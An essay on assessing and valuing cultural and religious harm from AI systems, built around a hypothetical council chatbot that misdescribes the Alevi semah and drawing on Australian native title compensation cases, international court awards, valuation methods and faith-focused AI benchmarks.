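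Juukan Gorge also suggests terms for the council's contract. The supplier should disclose the alternatives, such as a version that passes religious questions to a person. It should not use confidentiality clauses to stop Alevi reviewers from describing faults in public. Approval should lapse, or at least be reopened, when new evidence appears, whoever reports it. The questions about the semah should stay in the test set after the chatbot passes them, because the supplier may replace the model and bring the error back. Xanthaki (2025), in *Digitalization of cultural heritage*, similarly calls for decisions about digital heritage to be open to revision, and for institutions to assess the effects of digital collections before and after release.

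Other features depend on land. Planners can draw a boundary around a gorge but not around a chatbot, which has no site. Staff could replace the area of potential effects with a list of uses, such as lesson planning, hospital care and festival bookings, and trace how the chatbot's answers are used in each. This would cover the council's own departments but miss a resident who copies an answer into a tourist guide.

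A model also usually affects more than one community. The PKKP could say which people speak for which country, whereas Alevis live in many countries and disagree about their faith. A company that trains a model on songs from a thousand traditions would have to work out who speaks for each one. Xanthaki would give the first say to source communities, who keep a heritage alive or regard themselves as its custodians, ahead of researchers, artists and the general public. That puts Alevis before festival organisers, but it does not settle which Alevis should have that say. Free, prior and informed consent, the standard for Indigenous peoples, also requires someone with authority to give or refuse it.

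Refusing the chatbot would also achieve less than refusing a mine. The gorge survives if a state refuses the mine, but if the council refuses this chatbot, teachers may ask another one, which might describe the semah just as badly. Leaving the semah out of the chatbot is like routing a road around a shrine, except that the omission itself can harm a small faith.

The strongest reason to treat AI more leniently is that people can correct software. A mining company cannot test an explosion and then restore a rock shelter's 46,000 years of undisturbed history, and when courts award money for a lost connection to land, the land stays damaged. The supplier could test the chatbot's answer on a few Alevi readers before launch, and could fix an error in an afternoon. A minor error of this kind may not justify a planning inquiry.

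Correcting the chatbot does not undo what people have already done with its answers. Teachers would still have the worksheet, festivals their bookings, and another company might have trained a model on both. If the chatbot had revealed a secret ritual song, deleting the file would not make the song secret again. Staff should therefore rate how reversible the effect is separately from how reversible the software is, and base the deadline for corrections on how quickly the effect could become permanent. A month might be soon enough to correct a wrong date in the history of the semah, but even an hour could be too long for a secret song, so staff have to check for such songs before launch.

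## How courts put a sum on cultural and spiritual loss

People who suffer a cultural loss that nobody can undo may ask a court for money. Judges have valued few losses of this kind. The fullest reasoning comes from Australia, where courts have ruled three times on what a government or company owes Aboriginal peoples for damaging their spiritual connection to land. The courts awarded A$1.3 million, A$60 million and A$150 million, and had no formula for any of these sums.

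All three cases depend on native title, Australian law's recognition of the rights that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples hold in land under their own laws and customs. Holders can claim compensation when a government extinguishes or impairs those rights. Judges base economic loss on the land's market value and separately assess cultural loss, meaning the loss of spiritual and traditional connection to the land.

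### Timber Creek

Timber Creek is a small town in the Northern Territory, on the land of the Ngaliwurru and Nungali peoples. The territory's government had carried out 53 acts there, such as granting land and building public works, that extinguished or impaired native title. In 2016 Justice John Mansfield awarded A$1.3 million for cultural loss, in what SBS's *Full Judgment* calls the first case in which a court had to calculate the value of land rights. The High Court of Australia, in *Northern Territory of Australia v Mr A. Griffiths (Deceased) and Lorraine Jones* (2019), upheld that sum and settled the test that later judges have followed. Burley (2026), in *Yindjibarndi Ngurra Aboriginal Corporation RNTBC v State of Western Australia (No 2)*, the judgment in the most recent of the three cases, breaks the test into three inquiries:

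1. Which acts give rise to compensation?
2. What connection do the people have with the land under their own laws and customs?
3. What did the acts do to that connection?

The judge then sets compensation for the spiritual hurt at the amount that society "would rightly regard as an appropriate award for the loss". The High Court calls this a social judgment, which a trial judge makes and appeal courts monitor.

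The High Court also explained how to treat many small injuries. It compared the people's beliefs about their land to one large painting, and each act to a hole punched in it. A judge should assess the damage to the whole painting rather than measure each hole separately. By the same reasoning, council staff could not dismiss 20,800 false answers about the semah by rating each one negligible.

The award belongs to the group, which decides how to share it. Judges do not multiply a sum by the number of members, because later generations will suffer the loss too. They also do not award money for distress as such. The High Court said that cultural loss "is not just about hurt feelings", although strong feelings can be evidence of how much people have lost. This is close to the distinction between harm and offence, except that here offence can be evidence of harm.

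### McArthur River

The second case concerned a zinc, lead and silver mine in the Northern Territory and the port that serves it. The Gudanji, Yanyuwa and Yanyuwa-Marra peoples hold native title there. Their land contains many Dreamings, ancestral beings whose journeys shaped the country and still give people rights and duties in it. The mine's operator diverted the McArthur River, which cut the path of the Rainbow Snake Dreaming. In *Davey on behalf of the Gudanji, Yanyuwa and Yanyuwa-Marra Peoples*, Banks-Smith (2026) had to put a sum on the resulting loss.

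The claimants asked for A$225 million. They scaled the Timber Creek award up to the larger area, which gave A$133.79 million, and added nearly A$100 million because the damage was worse. Justice Banks-Smith rejected both figures. She reasoned that area matters only as a rough check, because a small place can hold many sacred sites while people may have little connection with a much larger one. She also rejected the other side's simple argument based on area, that the mine and port took up little of the peoples' land. She said these were not "just any areas" because the Dreamings were concentrated there.

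According to White & Case's *Australian Federal Court makes landmark decision on compensation entitlements for native title*, the judge treated harm to the Dreamings as the primary loss. She also considered environmental damage and the claimants' opportunity to comment on effects on sacred sites. She could compensate only for acts before 30 June 1996, which excluded the government's approvals for later expansion. She set the figure at A$60 million, then deducted 10%, or A$6 million, for benefits the claimants had received under an agreement with the mine's operator, which left A$54 million.

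FMG, the group of Fortescue companies defending the next case, quoted her remark that there is "no algorithm, no tariff and little precedent" for such an award.

### The Yindjibarndi evidence

Since 2012 the mining company Fortescue has dug iron ore from Yindjibarndi land in the Pilbara region of Western Australia without an agreement with the Yindjibarndi people's native title corporation. Its Solomon Hub mine has four large open pits, a railway and a dam for mining waste, and Fortescue has fenced off about 135 km². The Yindjibarndi claimed A$1 billion for cultural loss, or roughly A$1 million for each of about 1,000 people. The state argued for A$5 million to A$10 million, and Fortescue for no more than A$8 million.

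Justice Stephen Burley heard part of the case "on country", a term Aboriginal people use for land together with its waters, spirits and obligations. He visited rock shelters and creeks, looked down into the mine, and took evidence near Bangkangarra, a ceremonial place about 2 km away. Stanley Warrie, an elderly Yindjibarndi man, wept at the sight of the pits and called the area the cornerstone of his religion. Burley accepted this as authentic and spontaneous. He also learned of ceremonial matters restricted to men. To protect culturally sensitive material and financial details, the court at first published only a summary of its decision, according to Zillmann, Doyle and colleagues in *Federal Court delivers record cultural loss award*. Such redaction lets a community prove a loss without revealing its secrets to the public, although the community must still reveal them to a judge and the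 other side's lawyers.

Fortescue's own documents listed 240 heritage places from which it had removed artefacts. Mining had completely destroyed 124 of them. Fortescue had government approval for all of this, but no approval from the Yindjibarndi corporation. Burley did not price the sites individually. He accepted the anthropologist Kingsley Palmer's view that an inventory of numbered sites misses what matters, since some of the most important features, such as a creek, had no site number.

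The most useful finding for AI assessments concerns songlines, routes across the land that people record and maintain in song. The state pointed out that the Yindjibarndi still sing the main song cycle. Burley agreed that they could, but he found the ritual significance of the land deeply impaired, because the part of the song about the mined area now has a negative meaning. Angus Mack, a Yindjibarndi witness, said the damage was "like a limb of your body coming off". So a court has accepted that part of a practice can take on a worse meaning while people still perform it. Alevis could suffer a similar loss if the semah survives as a folk dance.

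Burley then weighed the facts that made the loss larger or smaller. The land had been almost untouched before the mine opened, the Yindjibarndi had exclusive rights over about 70% of the mine area, and they may not regain access to it until 2100. They could no longer teach their children there or care for the place. Against this, they still have other country, and most of the 563 km² in the claim lies outside the mine and has suffered much less. Many families had also moved to the town of Roebourne in the mid-twentieth century, though he found that this had not ended their spiritual connection. He discussed the amount over 28 paragraphs and set it at A$150 million in the last, which is a single sentence.

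### What the judge left out

The Yindjibarndi also sought compensation for a split in their community, which they blamed on Fortescue. From 2010 one group wanted to make its own deal with the company, while the main corporation held out for better terms. In an earlier case, another judge had found that Fortescue did much to organise a 2015 meeting and paid many of its expenses. That judge set aside a resolution passed at the meeting, partly because the notice of the meeting was misleading.

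Burley rejected this part of the claim for two reasons. First, the law compensates for the effects of a mining grant, and the negotiations came before the grants. Second, he found that Fortescue had not caused the split. The company may have "facilitated or exploited" the disagreement, but the members' differences were genuine, and blaming Fortescue for them would imply that those members had no will of their own.

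The first reason comes from the wording of one Australian statute, so an impact assessment can still record harm done by the way a company negotiates. The second deserves more attention, because Alevis are already divided and a supplier could truthfully say it did not start the argument. But a company that exploits a disagreement can still make it worse. If an assessor compares the community with how it would have been without the project, only the added division counts.

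Burley excluded two more items to avoid compensating the same harm twice. He gave nothing extra for psychological trauma, because the Yindjibarndi people's grief was already part of their cultural loss. He also did not compensate them separately for Fortescue's entry without permission, although Yindjibarndi law forbids it. He did count the separate spiritual pain of being unable to protect the land, carry out duties to it and look after visitors.

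### The arithmetic

The figures for the three cases, before interest, are as follows.

| | Timber Creek | McArthur River | Yindjibarndi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the acts | 1.27 km² | 130.7 km² | 563 km² |
| Cultural loss | A$1.3 million | A$60 million, before the deduction | A$150 million |
| Economic loss | A$320,250 | A$743,408 | A$136,757 |
| Cultural loss as a multiple of economic loss | 4 | 81 | 1,097 |
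| Cultural loss per km² | A$1.02 million | A$459,000 | A$266,000 |
| Economic loss per km² | A$252,000 | A$5,700 | A$243 |

Burley calculated that the 563 km² in the Yindjibarndi claim would be worth about A$576 million at the Timber Creek rate of A$1.02 million per km², and he rejected that sum as excessive. He also applied the rate to the mine alone, which gave about A$139 million. His award is only 8% higher, so a sceptical reader may suspect that this figure influenced him. But he wrote that earlier cases offered only "a point of comparison", and he never said he started from A$139 million and adjusted it.

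Early commentary put the Yindjibarndi award at about 1,500 times the economic loss, because Burley had expected that loss to be about A$100,000. Torre (2026) reports in *Federal Court issues orders in landmark native title compensation case* that the final order of 1 July 2026 set the loss at A$136,757. The correct multiple is therefore about 1,100.

The jump in the multiple from 4 to 1,100 mostly reflects the price of land, rather than judges taking spiritual loss far more seriously. Plots in a town cost much more than remote pasture, and judges exclude the value of the minerals underneath. If the economic loss per square kilometre had been the same for the Yindjibarndi land as at Timber Creek, the total economic loss would have been about A$142 million and the multiple would have been close to 1. The High Court had suggested that economic and cultural value can move in opposite directions,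 because people may already have lost some of their connection to land in a developed, expensive area.

An assessor should therefore not estimate cultural harm as a multiple of financial harm. For the semah, there may have been no financial loss, so this method could put the cultural harm at zero.

### The appeals

The Yindjibarndi corporation appealed the result in August 2026 after a unanimous vote at a community meeting. It wants economic loss to be calculated from mining royalties instead of grazing land, and it is challenging the ruling on social division, according to Torre (2026), in *Yindjibarndi Ngurra Aboriginal Corporation lodges Full Court appeal*. Fortescue paid A$150,353,909 in the meantime, then filed a cross-appeal in September.

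In its *Notice of Appeal* (2026), the State of Western Australia challenges Burley's method and calls the award manifestly excessive. It argues that he gave no adequate reasons for a sum 115 times the Timber Creek award and 2.5 times the one for McArthur River. It also argues that he was wrong to treat a rate per hectare as any kind of standard, and that he strayed into economic loss by considering whether the people's legal rights were exclusive. The court's public file, *Yindjibarndi Ngurra Aboriginal Corporation RNTBC v State of Western Australia & Ors* (2026), listed no appeal judgment as of 21 September. The A$150 million is one judge's figure, and three appeal judges may change it.

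### Awards by international courts

Other courts have compensated communities for cultural loss without tying the compensation to a grant of land rights. In *Plan de Sánchez Massacre v. Guatemala* (2004), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights considered a 1982 massacre in which soldiers and their collaborators killed 268 people, most of them Maya Achí. Survivors could not bury the dead with Maya rites. The killing of women and elders, who passed on the culture by word of mouth, also left what the court called a cultural vacuum. The court awarded each of 317 surviving victims US$20,000 for non-material harm and US$5,000 for material harm. It also ordered Guatemala to provide housing, health care and bilingual teachers, and to support the study and teaching of Maya Achí culture.

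The same court decided *Moiwana Community v. Suriname* in 2005. In 1986, soldiers had attacked a village of the N'djuka, descendants of people who escaped slavery, and killed at least 39 villagers. The survivors could not give the dead proper funerals, and they believed that angry spirits would harm them if they went home before justice was done. The court awarded each of 130 survivors US$10,000 for non-material harm and US$3,000 for material harm, and ordered Suriname to put US$1.2 million into a development fund. Judge Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade wrote separately that the N'djuka had suffered "spiritual damage", which he thought money could not repair.

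The International Criminal Court convicted Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi for his part in the 2012 destruction of ten religious and historic buildings in Timbuktu, Mali, mostly the tombs of Muslim saints. In 2017 the judges set his liability at €2.7 million, of which €2.12 million was for economic loss, €97,000 for damage to the buildings, and €483,000 for mental pain and the disruption of culture. He had no money, so the payment depended on the court's Trust Fund for Victims. The judges gave individual awards to people whose ancestors' tombs he had attacked, and to those whose livelihoods depended entirely on the buildings. Most of the rest was for the community.

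In 2022 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ordered Kenya to compensate the Ogiek, a forest people the government had evicted from the Mau Forest. The court awarded 100 million Kenyan shillings (about US$850,000) for non-material harm and 57.85 million for material harm. It set both amounts by equity, meaning its own sense of what was fair. It directed the money into a community development fund and also ordered Kenya to give the Ogiek collective title to their ancestral land.

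The non-material awards differ enormously per person. The Ogiek, about 20,000 people, would get a little over US$40 each. Survivors received US$10,000 each in Moiwana and US$20,000 each in Plan de Sánchez. The Yindjibarndi award, for mining on their land, comes to about US$108,000 per person, although the judge was not allowed to calculate it that way. Few people would call that mining a graver wrong than the massacres at Moiwana and Plan de Sánchez. The courts applied different laws in countries with very different incomes, and the Inter-American awards cover grief and fear as well as cultural loss, but the sums still cannot be used as a common scale.

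### Whether the sums are arbitrary

Opponents of money awards can point to the Yindjibarndi case. The two sides relied on the same High Court precedent but proposed A$5 million and A$1 billion, a 200-fold difference. Burley could have awarded A$100 million or A$250 million without changing the rest of his reasons. Even the ranking of awards is disputed. Fortescue argued that the Yindjibarndi had lost "much, much less" than the claimants at McArthur River, but Burley awarded them 2.5 times as much.

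Defenders reply that courts routinely award damages for things with no market price, such as pain and damage to reputation. Few people think an injured cyclist should get only the cost of the bicycle. Refusing to value cultural loss would in effect set its value at zero. If Burley had refused, the Yindjibarndi would have received A$136,757 plus interest for a mine that had completely destroyed 124 of their heritage places.

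The comparison with pain is good but incomplete, because judges have less to guide them when they value cultural loss. A judge who values a broken leg can consult thousands of earlier awards, and English judges can also use published guidelines that give a range for each type of injury. Australian states cap what a person can normally receive for the non-financial effects of defamation. These tools make it likely that two people with similar injuries will get similar sums, though they do not establish what pain is worth. Judges valuing cultural loss have three Australian awards to work from, one of which is under appeal.

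The economic half of these cases can also depend heavily on judgement, even though it is based on market prices. At Timber Creek, the trial judge valued the economic loss at 80% of the price of freehold land, the first appeal court at 65%, and the High Court at 50%. The cultural award of A$1.3 million did not change, but this does not prove that it was correct, because appeal courts do not replace such a sum just because they would have chosen another.

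The objection is therefore a strong argument against treating any of these sums as a measurement, but a weak one against awarding money at all. Burley's reasons give good grounds for saying that the loss was grave, lasting and shared by a whole people. They do not explain why it was worth A$150 million. Surveys of what people would accept or pay might narrow the range in some cases, but a court would still have to decide whether a price was the right way to describe the loss. An impact assessment has to rank and prevent harms rather than award compensation, so it can establish how grave, lasting and widely shared a loss is without putting a sum on it.

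### What an AI claim usually lacks

In each of these cases, the judges began with three things that people harmed by an AI system seldom have.

Compensation depends on an established right. The Yindjibarndi filed their native title claim in 2003 and won recognition in 2017, and only then could they get compensation for what had happened to the land. Alevis have no similar right over the semah, their ritual dance. Copyright does not normally protect a traditional dance, and UNESCO's listing of the semah gives nobody a claim to damages. A public council must respect freedom of religion, but a false description of a rite does not necessarily violate that freedom.

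A court also needs to identify the act that caused the harm. Burley had 36 leases and licences, each with a date and a map. A chatbot's harm may come from its training, a later update or thousands of private answers, and other sources may have spread the same mistake. Causation was hard to prove even at the mine, where experts disagreed about whether pumping had lowered the groundwater outside the site. Burley found that it had but gave this little weight in the award.

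Finally, someone must be entitled to claim compensation. Australian law recognises one corporation for the Yindjibarndi, so Fortescue knew whom to pay even though the community was divided. No Alevi association has that status, and it is an open question which of them should speak for the rest.

An AI claim is strongest when there is a right under existing law, evidence that it was infringed, and a claimant entitled to sue. In *Milpurrurru v Indofurn* (1994), Aboriginal artists sued a company that had imported carpets copying their designs. The artists owned the copyright, the carpets were in evidence, and the claimants were the artists themselves or people acting for artists who had died. An Australian court awarded them A$188,640, of which about A$70,000 reflected harm they had suffered within their own culture. A company whose image generator reproduced a living artist's sacred design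 could face a similar claim, but one whose chatbot misdescribed the semah, an Alevi ritual, probably could not.

The council could fill this gap in its contract with the supplier. Besides setting a deadline for correcting false descriptions of Alevi rites, the contract could name the associations that may enforce it and fix a payment for each week of delay. The amount would be as much a matter of judgement as Burley's A$150 million, but both sides would have agreed to it before anyone was harmed.

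## Ways to measure harm to identity and belief

Before the council can negotiate a payment for the chatbot's false descriptions of Alevi rites, staff need some idea of how bad the harm is and whether one version of the chatbot would do more harm than another. They could ask Alevis to rate the harm or put a price on it, track the practice of the rites with indicators that Alevis design, test the chatbot's answers, or take testimony. Some of these methods produce a ranking, others a sum of money or a written account, so a method that suits one decision can be useless for another.

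### Agreement and validity

Agreement means different raters give the same thing the same score. Validity means the score measures what staff want to know. Two bathroom scales that both read five kilos too high agree, but both are wrong. Similarly, two raters who have only seen the semah at festivals would both wrongly mark "folk dance" as a correct description.

High percentage agreement can also be misleading. Suppose two people check 100 answers about Alevis and each marks 90 of them as fine. If both chose at random at that rate, they would still agree on about 82 answers (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement rises from the chance level towards perfect agreement. If they agreed on 91 answers, kappa would be (91 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.5.

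Low agreement between raters can reflect real differences within a community rather than a fault in the method. When Bhagat and colleagues sorted Indian readers' complaints about AI-written stories, they chose not to calculate an agreement statistic, because one reader may object to a detail that another from the same region accepts. Instead, they discussed their differences until they reached a common view. If Alevis give opposite scores to an answer that places their faith within Islam, an average would hide their disagreement, which is itself a finding.

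### Ratings by the people affected

The simplest method is to describe a harm to the people who would suffer it and ask them to rate its severity, for example from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The ratings put harms in order of severity, but people usually can't say how much worse one level is than another, so averaging the ratings is risky. Suppose five Alevis rate the loss of the semah's songs 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5, and rate a slander 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4. The slander has the higher average (3.6 against 3.4), but the loss of the songs has the higher median (5 against 4).

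*AI Harmonics* proposes a way to rank harms without assigning numbers to their severity. It uses 816 annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC repository. Each annotation records the type of harm and the group that suffered it. Someone ranks the groups by how severe a harm to them would be. Each type of harm then gets a score between 0 and 1, which rises as more of its incidents affect groups near the top of the ranking.

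This score is close to an average rank, and the formula spaces the ranks evenly, so it partly restores the assumption about distances that the method was meant to avoid. Severity is also assigned to the affected group rather than to the event, so a lost rite and a rude caption count equally if both affect the same group. Experts made the annotations, although the framework is meant to capture the view of those affected.

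Asking Alevis directly would avoid that last problem but create others. People who oppose the chatbot have a reason to give the harm the worst rating, and people who have grown used to contempt may rate it as mild. Staff can reduce both effects by asking them to compare it with a familiar harm, such as a cem house closing for a month. If most Alevis say the false description is worse than the closure, staff have learned more than they would from a rating of "serious".

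### Stated preference and sacred values

Economists use stated-preference surveys to value things that nobody buys or sells. They describe a change, ask whether the respondent's household would pay a certain amount for it, and vary the amount between respondents. They then estimate a typical value from the share who say yes to each amount, and multiply that value by the number of households.

After the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues asked Americans what they would pay to prevent a similar spill. The median household would pay about $31, or roughly $2.8 billion nationwide (*Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, 2003). In 1993, an expert panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that careful surveys of this kind could give courts a starting point for assessing damages.

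England's highways agency also used the method to value the heritage benefit of moving a main road near Stonehenge into a tunnel, and put it at £955 million, according to the National Audit Office (2019). UNESCO's World Heritage Committee objected that the tunnel would damage the site. The survey measured how much the public valued a quieter monument, not the site's integrity.

It matters a great deal whether staff ask people what they would pay to prevent a harm or what they would accept as compensation for it. A poor family can offer little for a rite it considers priceless, but its income does not limit the compensation it would accept. Asking what people would pay can also imply that they lack a right they may already have. If staff ask Alevis what they would pay for an accurate description of the semah, they imply that Alevis are not already owed one.

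Some respondents refuse to name a price, or write zero because they reject the question. Analysts call these protest answers and often remove them. Suppose staff ask 100 Alevis what yearly payment would make up for the semah becoming a folk dance. Sixty refuse, and the other 40 ask for an average of €50. Removing the refusals gives a value of €50 per person, based only on those who named a price. Counting the refusals as zero gives €20 per person and treats the people who objected most as if they had lost nothing.

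Research on sacred values helps explain the refusals. A value is sacred in this sense when people treat it as beyond comparison with money or other everyday goods. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues told participants about a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital money. Participants thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the boy. But when he had to choose which of two boys to save, which the researchers call a tragic trade-off, they thought better of him if he took longer. An Alevi who considers a price for the semah may therefore feel that she has already betrayed it.

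Offering more money can make matters worse. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees about hypothetical peace deals. Among people who treated the disputed issue as sacred, adding money to a deal increased anger and support for violence. Their opposition softened when the deal required the other side to give up something it held sacred. Atran and Axelrod argue in *Reframing Sacred Values* (2008) that symbolic gestures, such as a sincere apology, can open negotiations that money cannot. A public correction from the mayor might do more for Alevis than a larger payment.

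A refusal in a survey doesn't prove that someone would refuse every exchange. Tetlock has also argued that people make trade-offs involving sacred values when somebody describes the trade-off in more acceptable terms. The Yindjibarndi, for example, held their land sacred and still claimed A$1 billion after a company mined it. Stated preference works best for changes that people already think of as purchases, such as a larger archive or more language classes, and worst for the losses that matter most to believers.

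### Break-even analysis

A council can sometimes avoid pricing a loss by asking how large it would have to be to justify the cost of preventing it. Cass Sunstein recommends this approach, called break-even analysis, in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). The US Justice Department had used it for disability rules that required more space in public toilets. The costs exceeded the benefits that officials could price, so they divided the shortfall by the expected number of visits. They judged that wheelchair users would value the added independence, safety and freedom from humiliation at no less than the break-even amount, which was about 5 cents or $2.20 a visit, depending on the type of toilet.

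If paying Alevi reviewers cost the council €12,000 a year, that would be €3 for each of the city's 4,000 Alevis, which seems easy to justify. But if most of the harm falls on 60 people who teach and dance the semah, the cost is €200 for each of them. Both figures are correct, so whoever chooses the group strongly influences how reasonable the cost looks.

The method is useful when the break-even figure is obviously low or absurdly high. Between those extremes, officials still need a view of the harm's size, which they lacked at the start. The break-even figure also doesn't estimate the harm, so a claimant could not use the €3 as a measure of damages. Rachel Bayefsky, in *Dignity as a Value in Agency Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2014), prefers that agencies treat dignity as a qualitative value and spell out what it requires in the case at hand. The council could write down that a public authority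 should not describe an act of worship as entertainment, then ask whether €12,000 is a reasonable price for following that principle.

### Indicators built by a community

Instead of asking how people feel about a loss, a community can decide which signs would show that something it values is healthy or failing. Tipa and Teirney (2006) developed the Cultural Health Index so that Māori could do this for streams in their area and report the results to water managers. The Ministry for the Environment's *A Cultural Health Index for Streams and Waterways* (2006) sets out its three parts:

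- Site status records whether a place has traditional significance and whether Māori would return to it.
- The *mahinga kai* score covers traditional food gathering, including which plants and animals live there and whether people can use them.
- The cultural stream health score covers the condition of the stream itself.

The index reports the three results separately, so a good score for the water does not hide that people no longer want to go there. The question about returning is particularly good because it is easy to answer, concerns behaviour, and could not be answered by an outsider testing the water's chemistry.

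A related tool is the Mauri Model, developed by the engineer Kepa Morgan. It considers *mauri*, or life force, for the family, the community, the tribal group and the ecosystem. The Sustainable Seas Challenge's *Navigating risk within iwi hapu* explains that users score each indicator from −2 to +2. A score of −2 means that the mauri is exhausted, and +2 means that it is fully restored. Morgan told Waatea News (2013) that conventional cost-benefit analysis misses this kind of limit, because "if you kill something, you've exhausted the mauri". Averaging the scores can also hide the limit. If three dimensions score +2 and the ecosystem scores −2, the plain average is +1, even though the ecosystem's mauri is exhausted.

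Such an index is hard to validate. The Bay of Plenty Regional Council's *Stream health assessments* (2014) compared cultural scores for streams in the Rotorua area with scores from biological indices. Some overlap is reassuring, since dirty water is bad for both fish and people who want to eat them, but a cultural score that always matched the biological ones would add no information.

Indicators written for one community also tend to work poorly for another. The University of Waikato's *Cultural Indicators and Frameworks Report* warns that users cannot assume a model is accurate until they have verified its indicators with the *hapū* (subtribe) affected. The council would therefore have to work with Alevis to write new indicators for the semah. They might count the young people who can perform it with its songs, and ask elders whether they would take a grandchild to a performance advertised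 as a semah. Staff need to take the first measurements before the chatbot launches so that they can compare later ones against them. The comparison could show a decline, but not how much of it the chatbot caused.

### What people in 13 countries consider sensitive

A large survey can help a supplier that sells to two hundred cities decide where to look first, which a local index cannot do. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 5,629 adults, conducted between September 2024 and January 2025. It covered thirteen countries in the Americas (the United States, Mexico and Brazil), Europe (Italy, France and Germany), Africa (Nigeria and Cameroon) and Asia (Japan, South Korea, Indonesia, India and the United Arab Emirates). Most of the researchers work for Google.

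Respondents chose the three identities, out of 19, that they considered most important to culture. They also rated how sensitive each one is for AI to depict.

| Identity | Chose it as important | Of those, also called it sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Religion or tradition | 48% | 66% |
| Family | 39% | 59% |
| Nationality | 36% | 53% |
| Ethnicity or tribe | 34% | 61% |
| Education | 29% | 53% |

The share choosing religion or tradition ranged from 32% in Italy and South Korea to 71% in Cameroon. Between 23% (Mexico) and 43% (Cameroon) of respondents said that AI tools should never represent some aspects of their culture, and many others were unsure. Examples included prayers, religious symbols, sacred texts and, in the United States, slavery. Respondents generally considered a wrong result more harmful than no result.

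The sample is weaker than its size suggests. The researchers set quotas for age and gender, aimed for at least 300 people in each country and weighted the answers to match local populations, but they reached only 56 people in Cameroon. Their age table shows no Nigerian respondents over 34, and 55% of the Americans were 18 to 24. Weighting can make a small group count for more, but it can't add the views of older Nigerians if the survey included none.

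The figures are a good reason to put religion on every supplier's checklist. But they measure sensitivity, and a topic can be sensitive without any harm occurring. They also don't show what Alevis consider sensitive, because the researchers did not survey Turkey and reported national totals, which they acknowledge can erase minorities. Alevis may want some songs kept out of a chatbot but still want it to describe the semah.

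### Faith and culture benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI models, with a rule for scoring the results. Several benchmarks now cover religion. The best known comes from the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI. The consortium's members are Brigham Young University (Latter-day Saint), Baylor University (Baptist), the University of Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva University (Jewish) (Deseret News, 2026).

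*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) describes the consortium's AllFaith benchmark, which has 150 questions on subjects such as grief, marriage and honesty. Most of the questions came from real ChatGPT conversations, filtered first by a language model and then by the researchers. Consortium members wrote the rest. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the answers, giving full marks for any mention of a religion, a religious leader or a practice such as prayer or meditation. The 27 models received full marks about 8% of the time.

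The researchers had 1,125 American adults rate 343 candidate questions to find out how often people expect religion to come up. The average rating was close to "maybe". The researchers then kept the 150 questions on which people's expectations and the models' behaviour differed most, so part of the measured gap comes from that selection. One of these questions is "How old is the universe?", and a model that answers only "13.8 billion years" scores zero. The benchmark is a valid test of whether models mention religion but not of harm, because an answer could recommend prayer and still call the semah a folk dance.

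The consortium checked its scoring more thoroughly in its test of advice about changing religion. OpenAI's GPT 5.4, one of the models under test, rated the answers, and six people from the research group also rated 28 of them. Israelsen and colleagues report an agreement of 0.96 among the six people and 0.90 between them and GPT 5.4, where 1 is perfect. The people and GPT 5.4 differed mainly on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that suggested combining two faiths, which the people rated as encouragement to convert and GPT 5.4 rated as loyalty to the old faith. Raters from outside the team might have differed more.

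*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a model's advice upholds the user's own faith, which is a more demanding test. People responsible for each of eight traditions, one of them secular, directed a language model that drafted 555 dilemmas from respected texts. Two other models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, scored the advice from −1 to +1. Their scores correlated at 0.83, but no human scored the advice, and Gemini was also one of the models tested. Expert reviewers audited three of the eight sets of dilemmas, reading a sample of ten from each.

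The method nearly failed because members of the same faith disagree. The researchers first wrote one set of dilemmas for all Protestants, and even with a guide to the faith, the average score ranged from +0.79 on Lutheran dilemmas to +0.32 on Methodist ones. They concluded that the scores measured which denomination the guide resembled. They replaced the set with 36 questions on which seven Protestant traditions give the same advice, and left the disputed questions unscored. An Alevi set built this way would leave out whether Alevism is part of Islam, the question on which a chatbot is most likely to wrong somebody. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026), the existing Islamic set, would be worse for Alevis because it takes 140 scenarios from a classical collection and builds them to Sunni standards.

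A benchmark can also penalise a model for respecting a user's freedom. In one *FaithfulBench* dilemma, a practising Catholic must decide about an assisted death for a dying father. GPT-5.6 Terra first gave advice in line with Catholic teaching and scored +1. When the user asked it to set the faith aside, it gave a secular answer and its score fell to −1. The lower score makes sense if harm means leading believers away from their tradition, but someone who wants to protect the *forum internum* will object that the user had every right to ask.

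Benchmarks for a single faith have similar limits. Graham and Noble (2026), in *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026*, tested 46 models for an evangelical organisation and found that scores on ethics changed significantly when the question included the words "according to Christianity". *When AI Is Your Pastor* (2026) presents another Christian benchmark, in English only, and cautions that it measures how models respond and not what happens to users, a limit that every benchmark here shares.

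| Instrument | Who wrote the tasks | Who scored the results |
|---|---|---|
| AllFaith | ChatGPT users and consortium members | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
| Conversion test | The researchers | GPT 5.4, with six people checking 28 answers |
| *FaithfulBench* | A language model, under human direction | Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Indian story study | The researchers | 108 people from the places in the stories |

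The Indian study is the best one for the council to copy. Alevis could mark what is wrong in the chatbot's lesson plans and funeral advice, and staff could rerun the same requests whenever the supplier changes the model.

### Structured testimony

Testimony can explain a loss that a score only registers. For example, a dancer can describe how the semah is now performed without its songs, a detail that a rating of 4 leaves out. In a structured interview, every witness answers the same questions: what the practice is and who may perform it, what has changed and since when, how the witness knows, what would put it right, and who in the community would disagree. Witnesses check the written record and mark anything that outsiders must not see. Staff then compare the accounts with other evidence, such as festival programmes.

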